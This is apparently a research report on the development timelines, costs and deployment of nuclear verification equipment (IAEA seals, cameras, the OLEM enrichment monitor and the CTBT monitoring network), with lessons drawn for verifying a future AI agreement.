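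The metal cap was harder to replace. Since 2004 researchers had been looking for ways to check it in the field, including a laser to read its surface pattern and an instrument to detect cuts in the wire. In 2011 Sandia and another US laboratory began work on a ceramic seal that they hoped could replace the metal cap. According to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), on 23 June 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a passive seal that inspectors could verify in the field. One was that the seal must hold its wire against a constant load of 30 kg.

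The IAEA developed the winning design itself. The field-verifiable passive seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. It needs no battery and can be attached without tools. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that the inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader when attaching the seal. On the next visit, the inspector takes new photographs and compares them with the reference ones, which gives a result without sending the seal to Vienna.

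The seal was still in development in 2021. The IAEA demonstrated it at its General Conference in 2022. By then, the agency had made some for pilot use and planned to expand deployment from 2023. We found no formal authorization date. Pilot use came two years after the requirements were published and 18 years after the first work on field checks. Two years is too short to use as the development time because it leaves out much of the earlier research on replacing the metal cap. The 18 years cover several designs and may include time when nobody was working on a replacement.

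### Why the old seals stayed

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Over 17,000 of them were passive seals, and most or all of those were probably metal caps, which the IAEA had by then used for more than 50 years. White and colleagues consider this risky because the longer a design stays in use, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it.

The metal cap has stayed in use partly because it's small, tough and simple. Enders, Baird and colleagues describe it in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021) as ingrained in the culture of safeguards, the IAEA's system of nuclear checks. They say a replacement has to balance cost, security and usability, and be acceptable where the IAEA shares equipment with others. For example, a more secure seal that takes twice as long to attach would expose inspectors to more radiation.

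The market is also small. Smartt told Nuclear Engineering International that 18,000 seals a year is still too few to give manufacturers much reason to develop a better seal on their own. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each. At that price, replacing the roughly 1,500 VACOSS seals the IAEA was using in 2006 would have cost several million dollars.

Switching to a new seal takes years even after it is approved. The IAEA began replacing VACOSS with EOSS in 2006, but kept the old seals in service until it had enough new ones. Richter expected this to take several years. About a decade after EOSS was approved, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues were studying, in *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, possible upgrades to the aging system and how to keep it reliable for another ten years.

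The IAEA can tolerate imperfect seals because it also periodically remeasures a small random sample of the sealed material, so a host who defeats a seal still risks getting caught. Re-executing random samples of declared work could provide a similar backup in a data centre. That would make it safer to deploy the first generation of AI verification devices before they are perfect, and to keep using them while engineers develop the second generation.

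### Dates and costs

Of the five seals, EOSS has the clearest requirement and approval dates. The prices below are recent but have no stated price year, and no development costs could be found for any of the seals.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
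|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Not found | Not found | Adapted from an existing US seal | By autumn 1966 | Not found | Not found | About $1 each for materials | About two staff to examine returned seals | Not found |
| VACOSS | Not found | By 1978 | Not found; third version by 1981 | Early 1990s | Not found; about 1,500 in use in 2006 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
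| EOSS | 1998 | By the late 1990s | Not found | Approved 2005, in use from 2006 | Not found | Not found | Up to a few thousand dollars each (general figure for electronic seals) | Not found | Not found |
| Remotely monitored sealing array | 2007 | 2009 | Not found | Approved by September 2016 | Not found; deployment starting in 2016 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | Requirements published 2020; work on field checks from 2004 | Not found | Not found | Pilot use by 2022; authorization date not found | Not found; expansion planned from 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

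## IAEA cameras and unattended monitoring equipment

Seals can't show what happens while a container or reactor is open. Refuelling a reactor can take weeks. The IAEA can't keep an inspector there the whole time, so it leaves cameras and radiation detectors running. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports over 1,400 cameras worldwide, and about 160 other monitoring systems with 700 detectors and sensors in more than 40 countries. If a detector registers a jump in radiation, an inspector can look at the pictures from that moment to see what caused it.

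### What an instrument has to do when nobody is there

Unlike most laboratory instruments, an unattended instrument has to keep working in a building that the host controls, with no one nearby to restart it after a power cut or notice a loose cable.

Unattended monitoring equipment has to run for months, so it can't waste power. The IAEA's current cameras take still pictures because filming would drain their batteries faster and give inspectors more to review. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. One picture every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is enough in a storage area where staff need a crane to move anything, while one every second produces 86,400 a day.

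The equipment also has to keep working when it loses power, especially as the host could cut the power deliberately. One detector, which the IAEA mounts on casks of spent fuel while they travel to storage, can record for eight weeks on its battery. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its surveillance, measurement and electronic sealing systems had an availability above 99.9% in the year to June 2025, thanks to redundant components, modular design and preventive maintenance. The IAEA calculates availability from failures per use, so fewer than one use in 1,000 ended in a failure.

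The instrument must sign its data so that the host can't pass off yesterday's picture as today's. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture. If anyone changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches, and nobody can calculate a new one without the key. Someone who stole the key could forge pictures, so the instrument must also reveal tampering. The camera's core has an active tamper detector that protects the keys, the image sensor and the critical electronics. Other IAEA instruments sit in sealed boxes covered with a special paint that shows any attempt to get in.

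### Replacing the cameras

For years the IAEA's standard camera systems used the DCM-14, a digital module from the mid-1990s. In 2003, expecting the module's components to become obsolete, the IAEA started a project to replace it with the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). According to *The Next Generation Surveillance System* (Queirolo and Stein, 2009), the IAEA asked its inspectors and technicians what they needed, held a workshop with outside experts, and published the requirements for comment before inviting bids. In late 2004 it gave the contract to a partnership of German and American companies, with support from both governments.

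The companies finished the conceptual design in April 2006 and the detailed design in March 2007. The detailed design put the image sensor on the same circuit board as the security electronics, so that a single tamper-indicating case could protect both. In the old system, an analogue camera sent its pictures along a cable to the DCM-14, so the IAEA had to protect the camera, the cable and the module from tampering. With a fisheye lens, one new camera could also record several views and potentially replace several old cameras.

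The IAEA accepted prototypes in September 2008, but by early 2009 other parts of the project were six months late. Key staff had left the contractor, the software had unexpected problems, and the IAEA was late in specifying how the system should encrypt its data. Two of these three causes had little to do with how hard the camera was to build. The encryption delay could easily happen again in AI verification, where the inspecting side may be several governments that have to agree on a security scheme before engineers can finish the device.

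In 2009 the project team expected final acceptance of the camera in July 2010. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the agency accepted it in June 2011, 11 months late. By then outside experts had assessed the camera's vulnerabilities, field tests had begun, and the IAEA was aiming for full authorization by the end of 2012. In October 2014, Hadfi's *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* reported that the system had reached the field implementation stage after more than five years of development.

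The camera took about six and a half years from contract to acceptance. Its planned authorization date was about nine years after the project started.

Installing the cameras has taken even longer than developing them. Hadfi expected the IAEA to replace more than 1,200 old cameras within four to five years, finishing by 2019. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had "almost completed" the change. Queirolo and Stein had foreseen some of the reasons for a slow transition. Technicians can reach some cameras only when a reactor shuts down, and the IAEA wanted to get full value from the DCM-14s it had only recently installed. Hadfi adds that outdated infrastructure at many facilities made installation harder.

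The designers let old cameras plug into the new system, so the IAEA could replace a site's central computer first and its cameras later. They planned for the new equipment to last 15 to 20 years, but the IAEA intended to start writing requirements for a successor in 2020–2021, before it had finished installing the first generation of NGSS cameras.

### The software that outlasted the cameras

Inspectors use review software to search the pictures for movement and compare what they see with the host's declarations. The IAEA's review program, GARS, was originally designed for the DCM-14. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) reports that inspectorates had used GARS for more than two decades and that it had become increasingly difficult to maintain.

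The new cameras added to the work of reviewing pictures because they could take sharper pictures more often. The IAEA recognised this in its programme for 2012–2013 and planned to develop and evaluate a modular review tool by June 2013. It was still doing final laboratory tests of the replacement, NGSR, around the start of 2020. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2021 that inspectors had tested NGSR and that it would significantly reduce review time. By 2025 the IAEA had also authorised deep-learning software to help analyse pictures from seven Canadian facilities.

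Better cameras arrived several years before software that could make full use of them. Network taps in a data centre would record far more data than a camera that takes one picture every ten minutes, so a schedule for AI verification needs to include time to develop the analysis software, even if the tap is simple.

### The enrichment monitor in Iran

The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) seems to have been developed very quickly. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Six months later, in January 2016, the IAEA had the new monitor running at Iran's Natanz plant. Before that, the agency had relied on samples, which could take three weeks or longer to ship to Austria and analyse.

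The monitor sits on the outside of a pipe that carries uranium gas. A detector counts the gamma rays of a particular energy that uranium-235 gives off. The count depends on the enrichment but also on how much gas is in the pipe, so other sensors measure pressure and temperature, from which the monitor works out the gas's density. After it subtracts background radiation, the calculation is essentially:

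enrichment = k × (gamma rays counted per second ÷ gas density)

Here k is a constant that engineers find by calibrating the monitor for a type of pipe. If the count doubles while the density stays the same, the enrichment has doubled, but if both double, there is more gas at the same enrichment. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of the monitor with gas at five enrichment levels, from 0.71% (natural uranium) to 93.7%, in which k was consistent.

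Engineers had been working on this kind of measurement for decades. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Development of an enrichment monitor for the Portsmouth GCEP* describes a monitor for the IAEA to use at an American centrifuge plant, based on experience with a prototype inside the plant. In January and February 1999, Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory installed a related device at Novouralsk in Russia. It measured the flow of uranium-235 as the plant diluted highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons, under an agreement with the United States. *OLEM* (2016), from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, traces OLEM's origin to the monitoring of that agreement.

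The IAEA also had experience with an earlier monitor, CEMO, which could only detect whether a plant was producing highly enriched uranium. In 2006 the IAEA set out a model approach for inspecting centrifuge plants, which included detecting any enrichment above the declared maximum. Oak Ridge demonstrated the concept behind a new flow and enrichment monitor in a test loop (*Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application*, 2010). Los Alamos tested another monitor with the enrichment company URENCO. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that it was normally accurate to better than 1%, although some readings jumped.

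A 2011 paper by L. Eric Smith and Alain Lebrun analysed the design and viability of an online monitor. *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, by Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner, then presented an engineered version. In October 2014, nine months before the Iran deal, *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, by Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, reported a recent field trial of prototypes.

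Substantial work remained. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) explains that the IAEA turned the American prototypes into robust field systems with its standard physical and data security. March-Leuba and colleagues were still refining the calibration in December 2015, using software dated 9 November. The IAEA says it had already planned to develop a real-time monitor, and that support from member states let it speed up the work for the deal.

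Depending on the starting date, OLEM took anything from six months to 17 years:

| Clock starts | Time to first use in January 2016 |
|---|---|
| Related flow monitor installed in Russia (early 1999) | 17 years |
| IAEA's model approach for centrifuge plants (June 2006) | 9½ years |
| Design analysis published (2011) | 4 to 5 years |
| Iran deal agreed (July 2015) | 6 months |

The six months are good evidence of how quickly an inspectorate can turn a field-tested prototype into a working system when an agreement requires it. Verification of an AI agreement could start similarly fast only if prototypes had already gone through field trials when states signed it.

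The monitor's location also helped. CEMO measured gas close to the centrifuges, where the pressure is very low, while OLEM measures it further along, where the pressure is roughly ten times higher. The signal is stronger there, and March-Leuba and colleagues note that operators are less concerned about revealing proprietary information. Designers of AI verification devices might likewise find a measurement point that gives inspectors the information they need while exposing fewer of the host's secrets.

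The 2011 analysis also covered monitoring the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave a plant. The United States transferred an unattended system for this to the IAEA in the year to June 2025, about nine years after OLEM's first use. The cylinder system may have been harder to build, and the Iran deal did not speed up its development as it did OLEM's.

### Monitors built into a plant

The IAEA added monitors to an existing plant at Natanz, but at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan it needed them throughout a large new facility. Rokkasho recovers plutonium from spent fuel, and Fournier gives its annual capacity as 800 tonnes of uranium or 8 tonnes of plutonium. Engineers designed more than 20 monitoring systems for it, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors. The systems send their data in real time to an IAEA centre at the plant.

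Once such a plant is running, radiation keeps people out of many areas, so adding a forgotten detector can be very difficult. The monitors have to go in during construction. Technicians can't mount a detector on a pipe until the pipe is there, so construction delays also delay the monitors. Inspectors also have to check that the building matches the declared design. The European Commission's research centre developed a 3D laser scanner for this purpose at Rokkasho.

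The neighbouring J-MOX plant, which will turn recovered plutonium into fuel, shows how long such a delay can last. The IAEA's programme for 2012–2013 already included a separate project for the plant's monitoring system. Construction restarted in September 2022, and in August 2024 Japan told the IAEA it expected to complete the main building by the end of March 2028. By mid-2025 the IAEA had four systems for measuring fuel in the plant's glove boxes ready to ship, and the rest were in the final stage of development.

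If the building is finished on time, the monitors will enter routine use at least 16 years after the 2012–2013 programme, and some of that time will have been spent waiting for the building. Retrofit devices for data centres would avoid much of this dependence on construction schedules, but features built into new chips or new data centres would still depend on the manufacturer's or builder's schedule.

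### Who pays for development

The IAEA's regular budget pays for some development, such as NGSR. But the agency has no dedicated budget for research and development, according to its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020). It relies on Member State Support Programmes, through which governments volunteer money, experts, equipment and access to nuclear facilities for testing. By mid-2025, 23 states and the European Commission were supporting 281 tasks.

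Every two years the IAEA publishes a list of what it needs. *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) contains 26 plans and explains how a need becomes a project. IAEA staff write a proposal, and a coordination team sends it to governments that might help. If a government accepts, it and the IAEA each appoint someone to oversee the work, and they agree on a plan and meet to review progress. If no government accepts, the proposal can wait for years.

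In 2009 the IAEA asked the United States to help develop a way to check spent fuel inside sealed storage casks by scanning them for gamma rays. The proposal was still outstanding when the IAEA drew up its programme for 2012–2013, so the agency planned to build a scanner itself if the United States declined. A proposal to Australia for technical manuals had been outstanding since 2008.

The part of the IAEA's verification programme without funding has also grown:

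| Two-year period | Unfunded amount |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | €45.7 million |
| 2020–2021 | €65.6 million |
| 2022–2023 | €69.1 million |

These sums cover the whole verification programme, not just new equipment, and the IAEA does not say which year's prices it uses. They also leave out contributions that are hard to price, such as equipment that governments develop in their own laboratories. Developing verification technology therefore costs more than the IAEA's accounts show, and nobody can work out the cost of OLEM, for instance, from the IAEA's budget alone.

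Relying on donors can speed up a project that a rich government cares about. American laboratories developed OLEM, and the Iran deal gave member states a strong reason to help finish it. But less prominent work can stall. In 2020 the IAEA reported long waits for outside vulnerability assessments and warned that some might never be completed adequately. It also lacked the space and resources for a planned centre where one team would attack its instruments and another would defend them, so the plan was on hold. A shortage of testers could delay many devices at once, even if donors pay to develop each one.

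Paying for development also doesn't guarantee money for deployment. In its 2012–2013 programme, the IAEA warned that it needed more resources to benefit fully from costly projects such as NGSS. By mid-2025, the IAEA had finished installing cameras at one Canadian reactor site but was still discussing the costs and funding of equipment at others.

Equipment also has to be replaced as it wears out. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items in its register, including IT and laboratory equipment, which had cost over €259 million in total. From the late 2020s it expects replacements to cost more than the funding it has historically received for them. An AI inspectorate would need a dependable budget for testing, installing and replacing equipment, as well as for developing it.

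### Dates and costs

Public sources don't give individual costs for these systems. J-MOX is listed as "not reached" because the plant is unfinished and work remains on the monitors.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
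| NGSS cameras | 2003 | Contract late 2004 | Prototypes accepted September 2008 | Field tests from 2011; authorization planned for end of 2012, actual date not found | Almost complete by mid-2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| NGSR review software | By the 2012–2013 programme | Not found | By early 2020 | Not found; user acceptance tests by 2021 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
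| OLEM | Model approach for centrifuge plants 2006 | Not found; design analysis 2011 | Field trial by October 2014 | January 2016 | Not found; gradual expansion planned from 2016 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Rokkasho reprocessing monitors | Not found | Not found | Not found | In use by June 2016 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| J-MOX monitors | By the 2012–2013 programme | Not found | Not found; four systems built and tested by mid-2025 | Not reached | Not reached; main building due March 2028 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

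## The nuclear-test monitoring network, from seismology research to a global system

The IAEA's seals and cameras monitor sites that a state has declared, but monitoring for a nuclear-test ban has to cover the whole planet. The only sign of a well-contained underground test may be a tremor that looks like an earthquake. The International Monitoring System (IMS) now uses hundreds of stations to monitor for such tests. Its history goes back to the late 1950s, when hardly anyone knew what an underground nuclear explosion looked like on a seismograph.

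### Earthquake or explosion?

On 19 September 1957, the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion that fully contained its radioactive products. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes that about ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size. A monitoring network has to detect the waves, work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and locate that event, and then someone has to decide what caused it.

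In 1958 experts accepted only one method for telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave to arrive (the P-wave) should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake should make the ground drop first at some stations. But the first movement is often so faint that background noise hides it.

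A host country could also falsify a station's data. Western experts pointed out that swapping a few wires in a station would make an upward movement look like a downward one, which could disguise an explosion as an earthquake. Because of this authentication problem, they were unwilling to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to design a test-monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and wanted to leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers. This network was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate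 the rest. Estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 a year (American).

All these figures relied on nuclear data from a single explosion, and more data made detection look harder. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada implied perhaps 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes equivalent to a given yield as previously estimated. The proposed network would therefore work only down to about 20 kilotons instead of five. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then showed that a country could cheat by setting off a test in a large underground cavity, which in theory could shrink the seismic signal by up to 300 times. This method is known as decoupling. A US government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely.

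The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Having experts try to defeat a monitoring system is normal good practice, but it can look like bad faith if only one side does it. AI negotiators could avoid some of this suspicion by running joint red teams from the start.

### Seven inspections or three

Doubt about identification led to an argument over how often inspectors could visit suspicious sites. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy lowered the US request to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. According to Daley, the United States was asking for seven in early 1963 and the Soviet Union was offering three.

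The two sides also could not agree on whether to place seven or three sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. These "black boxes", which American and Soviet scientists had jointly suggested in 1962, were an early proposal for unattended monitoring.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the parties couldn't agree on the number of inspections for a full ban. The treaty they signed relied entirely on national technical means.

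Technical doubt was only part of the cause. Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either number, and that each government was choosing how much uncertainty to accept. Richards and Zavales add that a full ban would probably have lacked enough support in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

Still, the doubt was much greater than it should have been. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

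One source of error was the formula that relates an explosion's seismic magnitude, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y. In 1960 both sides were willing to consider a treaty that banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75, but nobody knew what yield that meant:

| Formula (logarithms to base 10) | Origin | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American working formula, around 1960 | 19 kilotons |
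| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada test site, published 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, published 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

The limit would have been nearly eight times stricter at the Soviet site than American experts believed. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the waves matched those of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter didn't accept the report because it lacked supporting details, but it was probably right. American and Soviet teams didn't take measurements at each other's nuclear test sites until the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

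### Project Vela

The United States responded to these doubts with Project Vela, which began in 1959, four years before the treaty, under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Berkner's panel had outlined budgets of about $18 million a year for better instruments and basic seismology, and another $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. Until then, national support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The government funded seismology at the recommended level, which raised its budget about 25-fold.

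Much of the early progress came from better instruments. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad, all recording in the same format on photographic paper. Researchers found that lowering a seismometer into a deep borehole made signals five to ten times clearer against the noise. Better earthquake records also lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962, the United States expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size in the Soviet Union each year.

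One discouraging result came from Gnome, a three-kiloton device that the United States exploded about 350 metres down in New Mexico in December 1961. Seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 km, which would have marked it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that the true site would have been outside the area open to inspection under Soviet proposals. Seismic waves travel at different speeds in different regions, and correcting for that requires data from events whose locations are already known.

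The method that finally worked compares the magnitude mb, which measures waves that travel through the body of the Earth, with the magnitude Ms, which measures slower waves that spread over its surface. At the same mb, the surface waves from an earthquake are on average more than six times larger than those from an explosion, and the difference can be much greater. One American test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Because these scales are logarithmic, the test's surface waves were about 160 times weaker.

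Seismologists published early evidence for this method in 1963, too late to influence the talks. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network designed in Geneva. The United States also paid for a large array of seismometers in Norway, called NORSAR. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had detected every test.

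Solving the identification problem therefore took about ten years of well-funded research. A treaty banning underground tests took almost three decades more, so the technical solution wasn't enough to produce one.

Even with generous funding, parts of Vela ran late. In 1962 planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton decoupling experiment. By 1965 they had spent more than that and hadn't started building the cavity. Someone trying to hide a real test would face the same engineering problem and also have to keep the digging secret.

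### The Group of Scientific Experts

A monitoring network needs scientific methods for identifying explosions, and it needs dozens of governments to agree on instruments, data formats and procedures. After a meeting of experts in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce such a network. They proposed a continuous process, which led the disarmament conference in Geneva to create the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

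*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes the group's task as specifying a global network chosen from existing and planned stations, the links to carry its data, and the centres to process that data. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* (North and Stead) reports that over 50 countries took part in the group's work over two decades. The group worked by consensus, so every report, procedure and data format needed unanimous agreement.

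At first the group planned mostly to exchange short lists of measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was. In the 1970s national centres sent these by telex at about 80 bits per second. Full recordings of the waves, which let an analyst at another centre check the measurements, contained far more data, so the group planned to exchange them only on request, for events of particular interest.

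It ran three large tests, mainly using natural earthquakes:

| Test | Dates | Stations taking part | What it tried out | Main limits and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Not found | Exchange of measurements over the weather services' network | No routine exchange of full recordings |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 (main phase) | 60 in 34 countries | Measurements and recordings, analysed at four centres | Late data, uneven coverage, conflicting results |
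| Third | 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 (full-scale phase) | 127 in 45 countries by early 1996 | Continuous operation with one centre | Slow recruitment of countries, unreliable equipment and links |

The first test was limited, but according to the Conference on Disarmament, it was the first to make regular use of the weather network, and it helped the group develop procedures for later tests.

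The group agreed on the second test in 1987 and ran its main phase in 1991. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and then compared their results. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group said many components had worked well. But about 20% of the reported wave arrivals came in after the deadline, and more than half of the arrivals couldn't be matched to any event. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres. Most bulletins were a day or two late, and a few were at least 15 days late.

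Nearly half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network detected many small quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America poorly. It also mislocated many larger earthquakes. According to North and Stead, a major conclusion was that a single data centre would work better than four.

According to *Norway's NDC* (1996), the group decided in 1993 to run its third test, partly to give negotiators timely technical information. A prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, collected and analysed the data. It published a bulletin for every day of the five-year test except one week in May 1995, when its database failed. The bulletins listed 99,212 events.

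In 2000, analysts at the centre were still rejecting about half of the events its software proposed and adding about 10% of the events in the final bulletin. Ringdal (1996) says in *Monitoring a CTBT* that signing up countries had been harder and much slower than expected. Countries often needed money or technical help from another country first. Ringdal also warns that the system needed more backup equipment to reach its target of at least 99% reliability, as well as further work on authentication.

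Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The third test used one data centre, with about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones planned. The treaty also provides for one data centre, with 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the test by January 1996.

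### Did two decades of technical work come first?

Daley cites the group as evidence that shared technical testing can precede political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because it took two decades and had an established arms-control system around it. The claim about testing is broadly right for the seismic network. When negotiations began, governments already had a design, results from two large tests, and scientists who had worked together for years.

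But the 20 years are a poor measure of how long the engineering took. During its first mandate, from August 1976 to March 1978, the group met for less than seven weeks in total, although laboratories in the member countries worked between sessions. Seven years passed between the first test and the main phase of the second.

Politics also held back the design. Some governments had long objected to sharing continuous recordings in real time, and North and Stead write that rapid political changes removed those objections after the second test. The group then took at most two years to get from deciding on the third test to full-scale operation. This suggests that the group could have moved faster earlier if governments had let it, although computers and data links also improved greatly during the wait.

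Some of the technical work came after the agreement. The third test reached full scale a year after negotiations began and ended more than three years after the treaty opened for signature. In 1991 the group still hadn't studied how to identify the source of a seismic event, though it regarded identification as crucial for governments monitoring a ban. The IMS data centre calculates measures that help states rule out earthquakes, but it still leaves the final judgement to them.

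A similar group for AI verification could start by agreeing on data formats and testing equipment before any treaty exists. Earthquakes gave seismologists a daily supply of test signals that belonged to nobody, but an AI group would need to create workloads that every member was willing to share.

### Building the network since 1996

In November 1996 the countries that had signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission to build its verification system. Its staff started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, and the organisation usually goes by the name CTBTO. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, a total of 337 facilities. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the position at the end of 2025:

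| Type of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, as a supplement to the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at some stations radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
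| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Certification here is the network's formal acceptance of a station that has met all its technical requirements.

Progress has slowed sharply. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a 2020 conference abstract, shows that the network was 89% complete by then. The network added only seven facilities by the end of 2025. At that pace, the remaining 30 would take more than 20 years. Thirteen of the 28 uncertified stations hadn't reached contract negotiations.

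In March 2026 the CTBTO signed an agreement with Côte d'Ivoire covering stations in Dimbokro, and in April it reported that an infrasound station in Antarctica had brought the United States close to completing its part of the network.

### Why some sensors took longer

In 1996 Ringdal called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the Group of Scientific Experts. Many countries already had suitable earthquake-research stations, so they could upgrade equipment instead of starting from nothing.

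The prototype data centre received its first continuous infrasound data in November 1995, almost a year after it began full-scale seismic work. The first IMS infrasound array joined in December 1999. North and Stead blame the slow progress on too few arrays with the right layout and too few signals from known sources to calibrate them. Sound's travel time to a station also varies with location and season, so engineers had to model the atmosphere as well as build the sensors.

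Infrasound has since caught up, with 90% of its stations certified compared with 91% of seismic stations. Equipment for detecting radioactive gases is still behind. The CTBTO plans 40 of these systems at its radionuclide stations, but by the end of 2025 it had installed 32 and certified 26, or 65%. These systems matter because a large chemical explosion can produce seismic waves much like those of a small nuclear one, and radioactive xenon escaping from the ground can help show which it was.

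Air always contains some radioactive xenon, and the amount varies greatly, so better detectors solve only part of the problem. CTBTO has run a programme to understand this background since 2008, and in 2025 it was still operating three transportable detectors in Japan for this work. Analysts also have to model the weather to work out where the gas came from. The equipment keeps changing too, and CTBTO installed five next-generation gas systems in 2025.

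AI verification could develop just as unevenly, with network taps ready before on-chip features. Even once a sensor works, it may take years of data to interpret its readings reliably.

### Permission, weather and repairs

Even after instruments are developed, they need sites, and the network's are spread across 89 host countries. By the end of 2025, 50 of these countries had signed an agreement or arrangement with CTBTO on the facilities they host, and only 42 of those were in force. The terms include exempting equipment from taxes and customs duties. Indonesia's agreement took effect in 2025, 29 years after the country signed the treaty. CTBTO's only new certification that year was an infrasound station in China.

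Many of the stations are on remote islands or in Antarctica, where weather and transport limit when engineers can work. One hydroacoustic station is off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. To repair its undersea cable, the CTBTO had to test the cable from the shore, order a replacement section and find a suitable ship, and it scheduled the repair for 2026. Long power cuts and maintenance at some sites helped reduce the communications network's availability to 96.6% in 2025, below the target of 99.5%. Excluding those sites, availability was 99.6%.

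The treaty requires host countries to pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations. This has been a serious problem for developing countries without a national maintenance programme, and the European Union and several governments have had to help.

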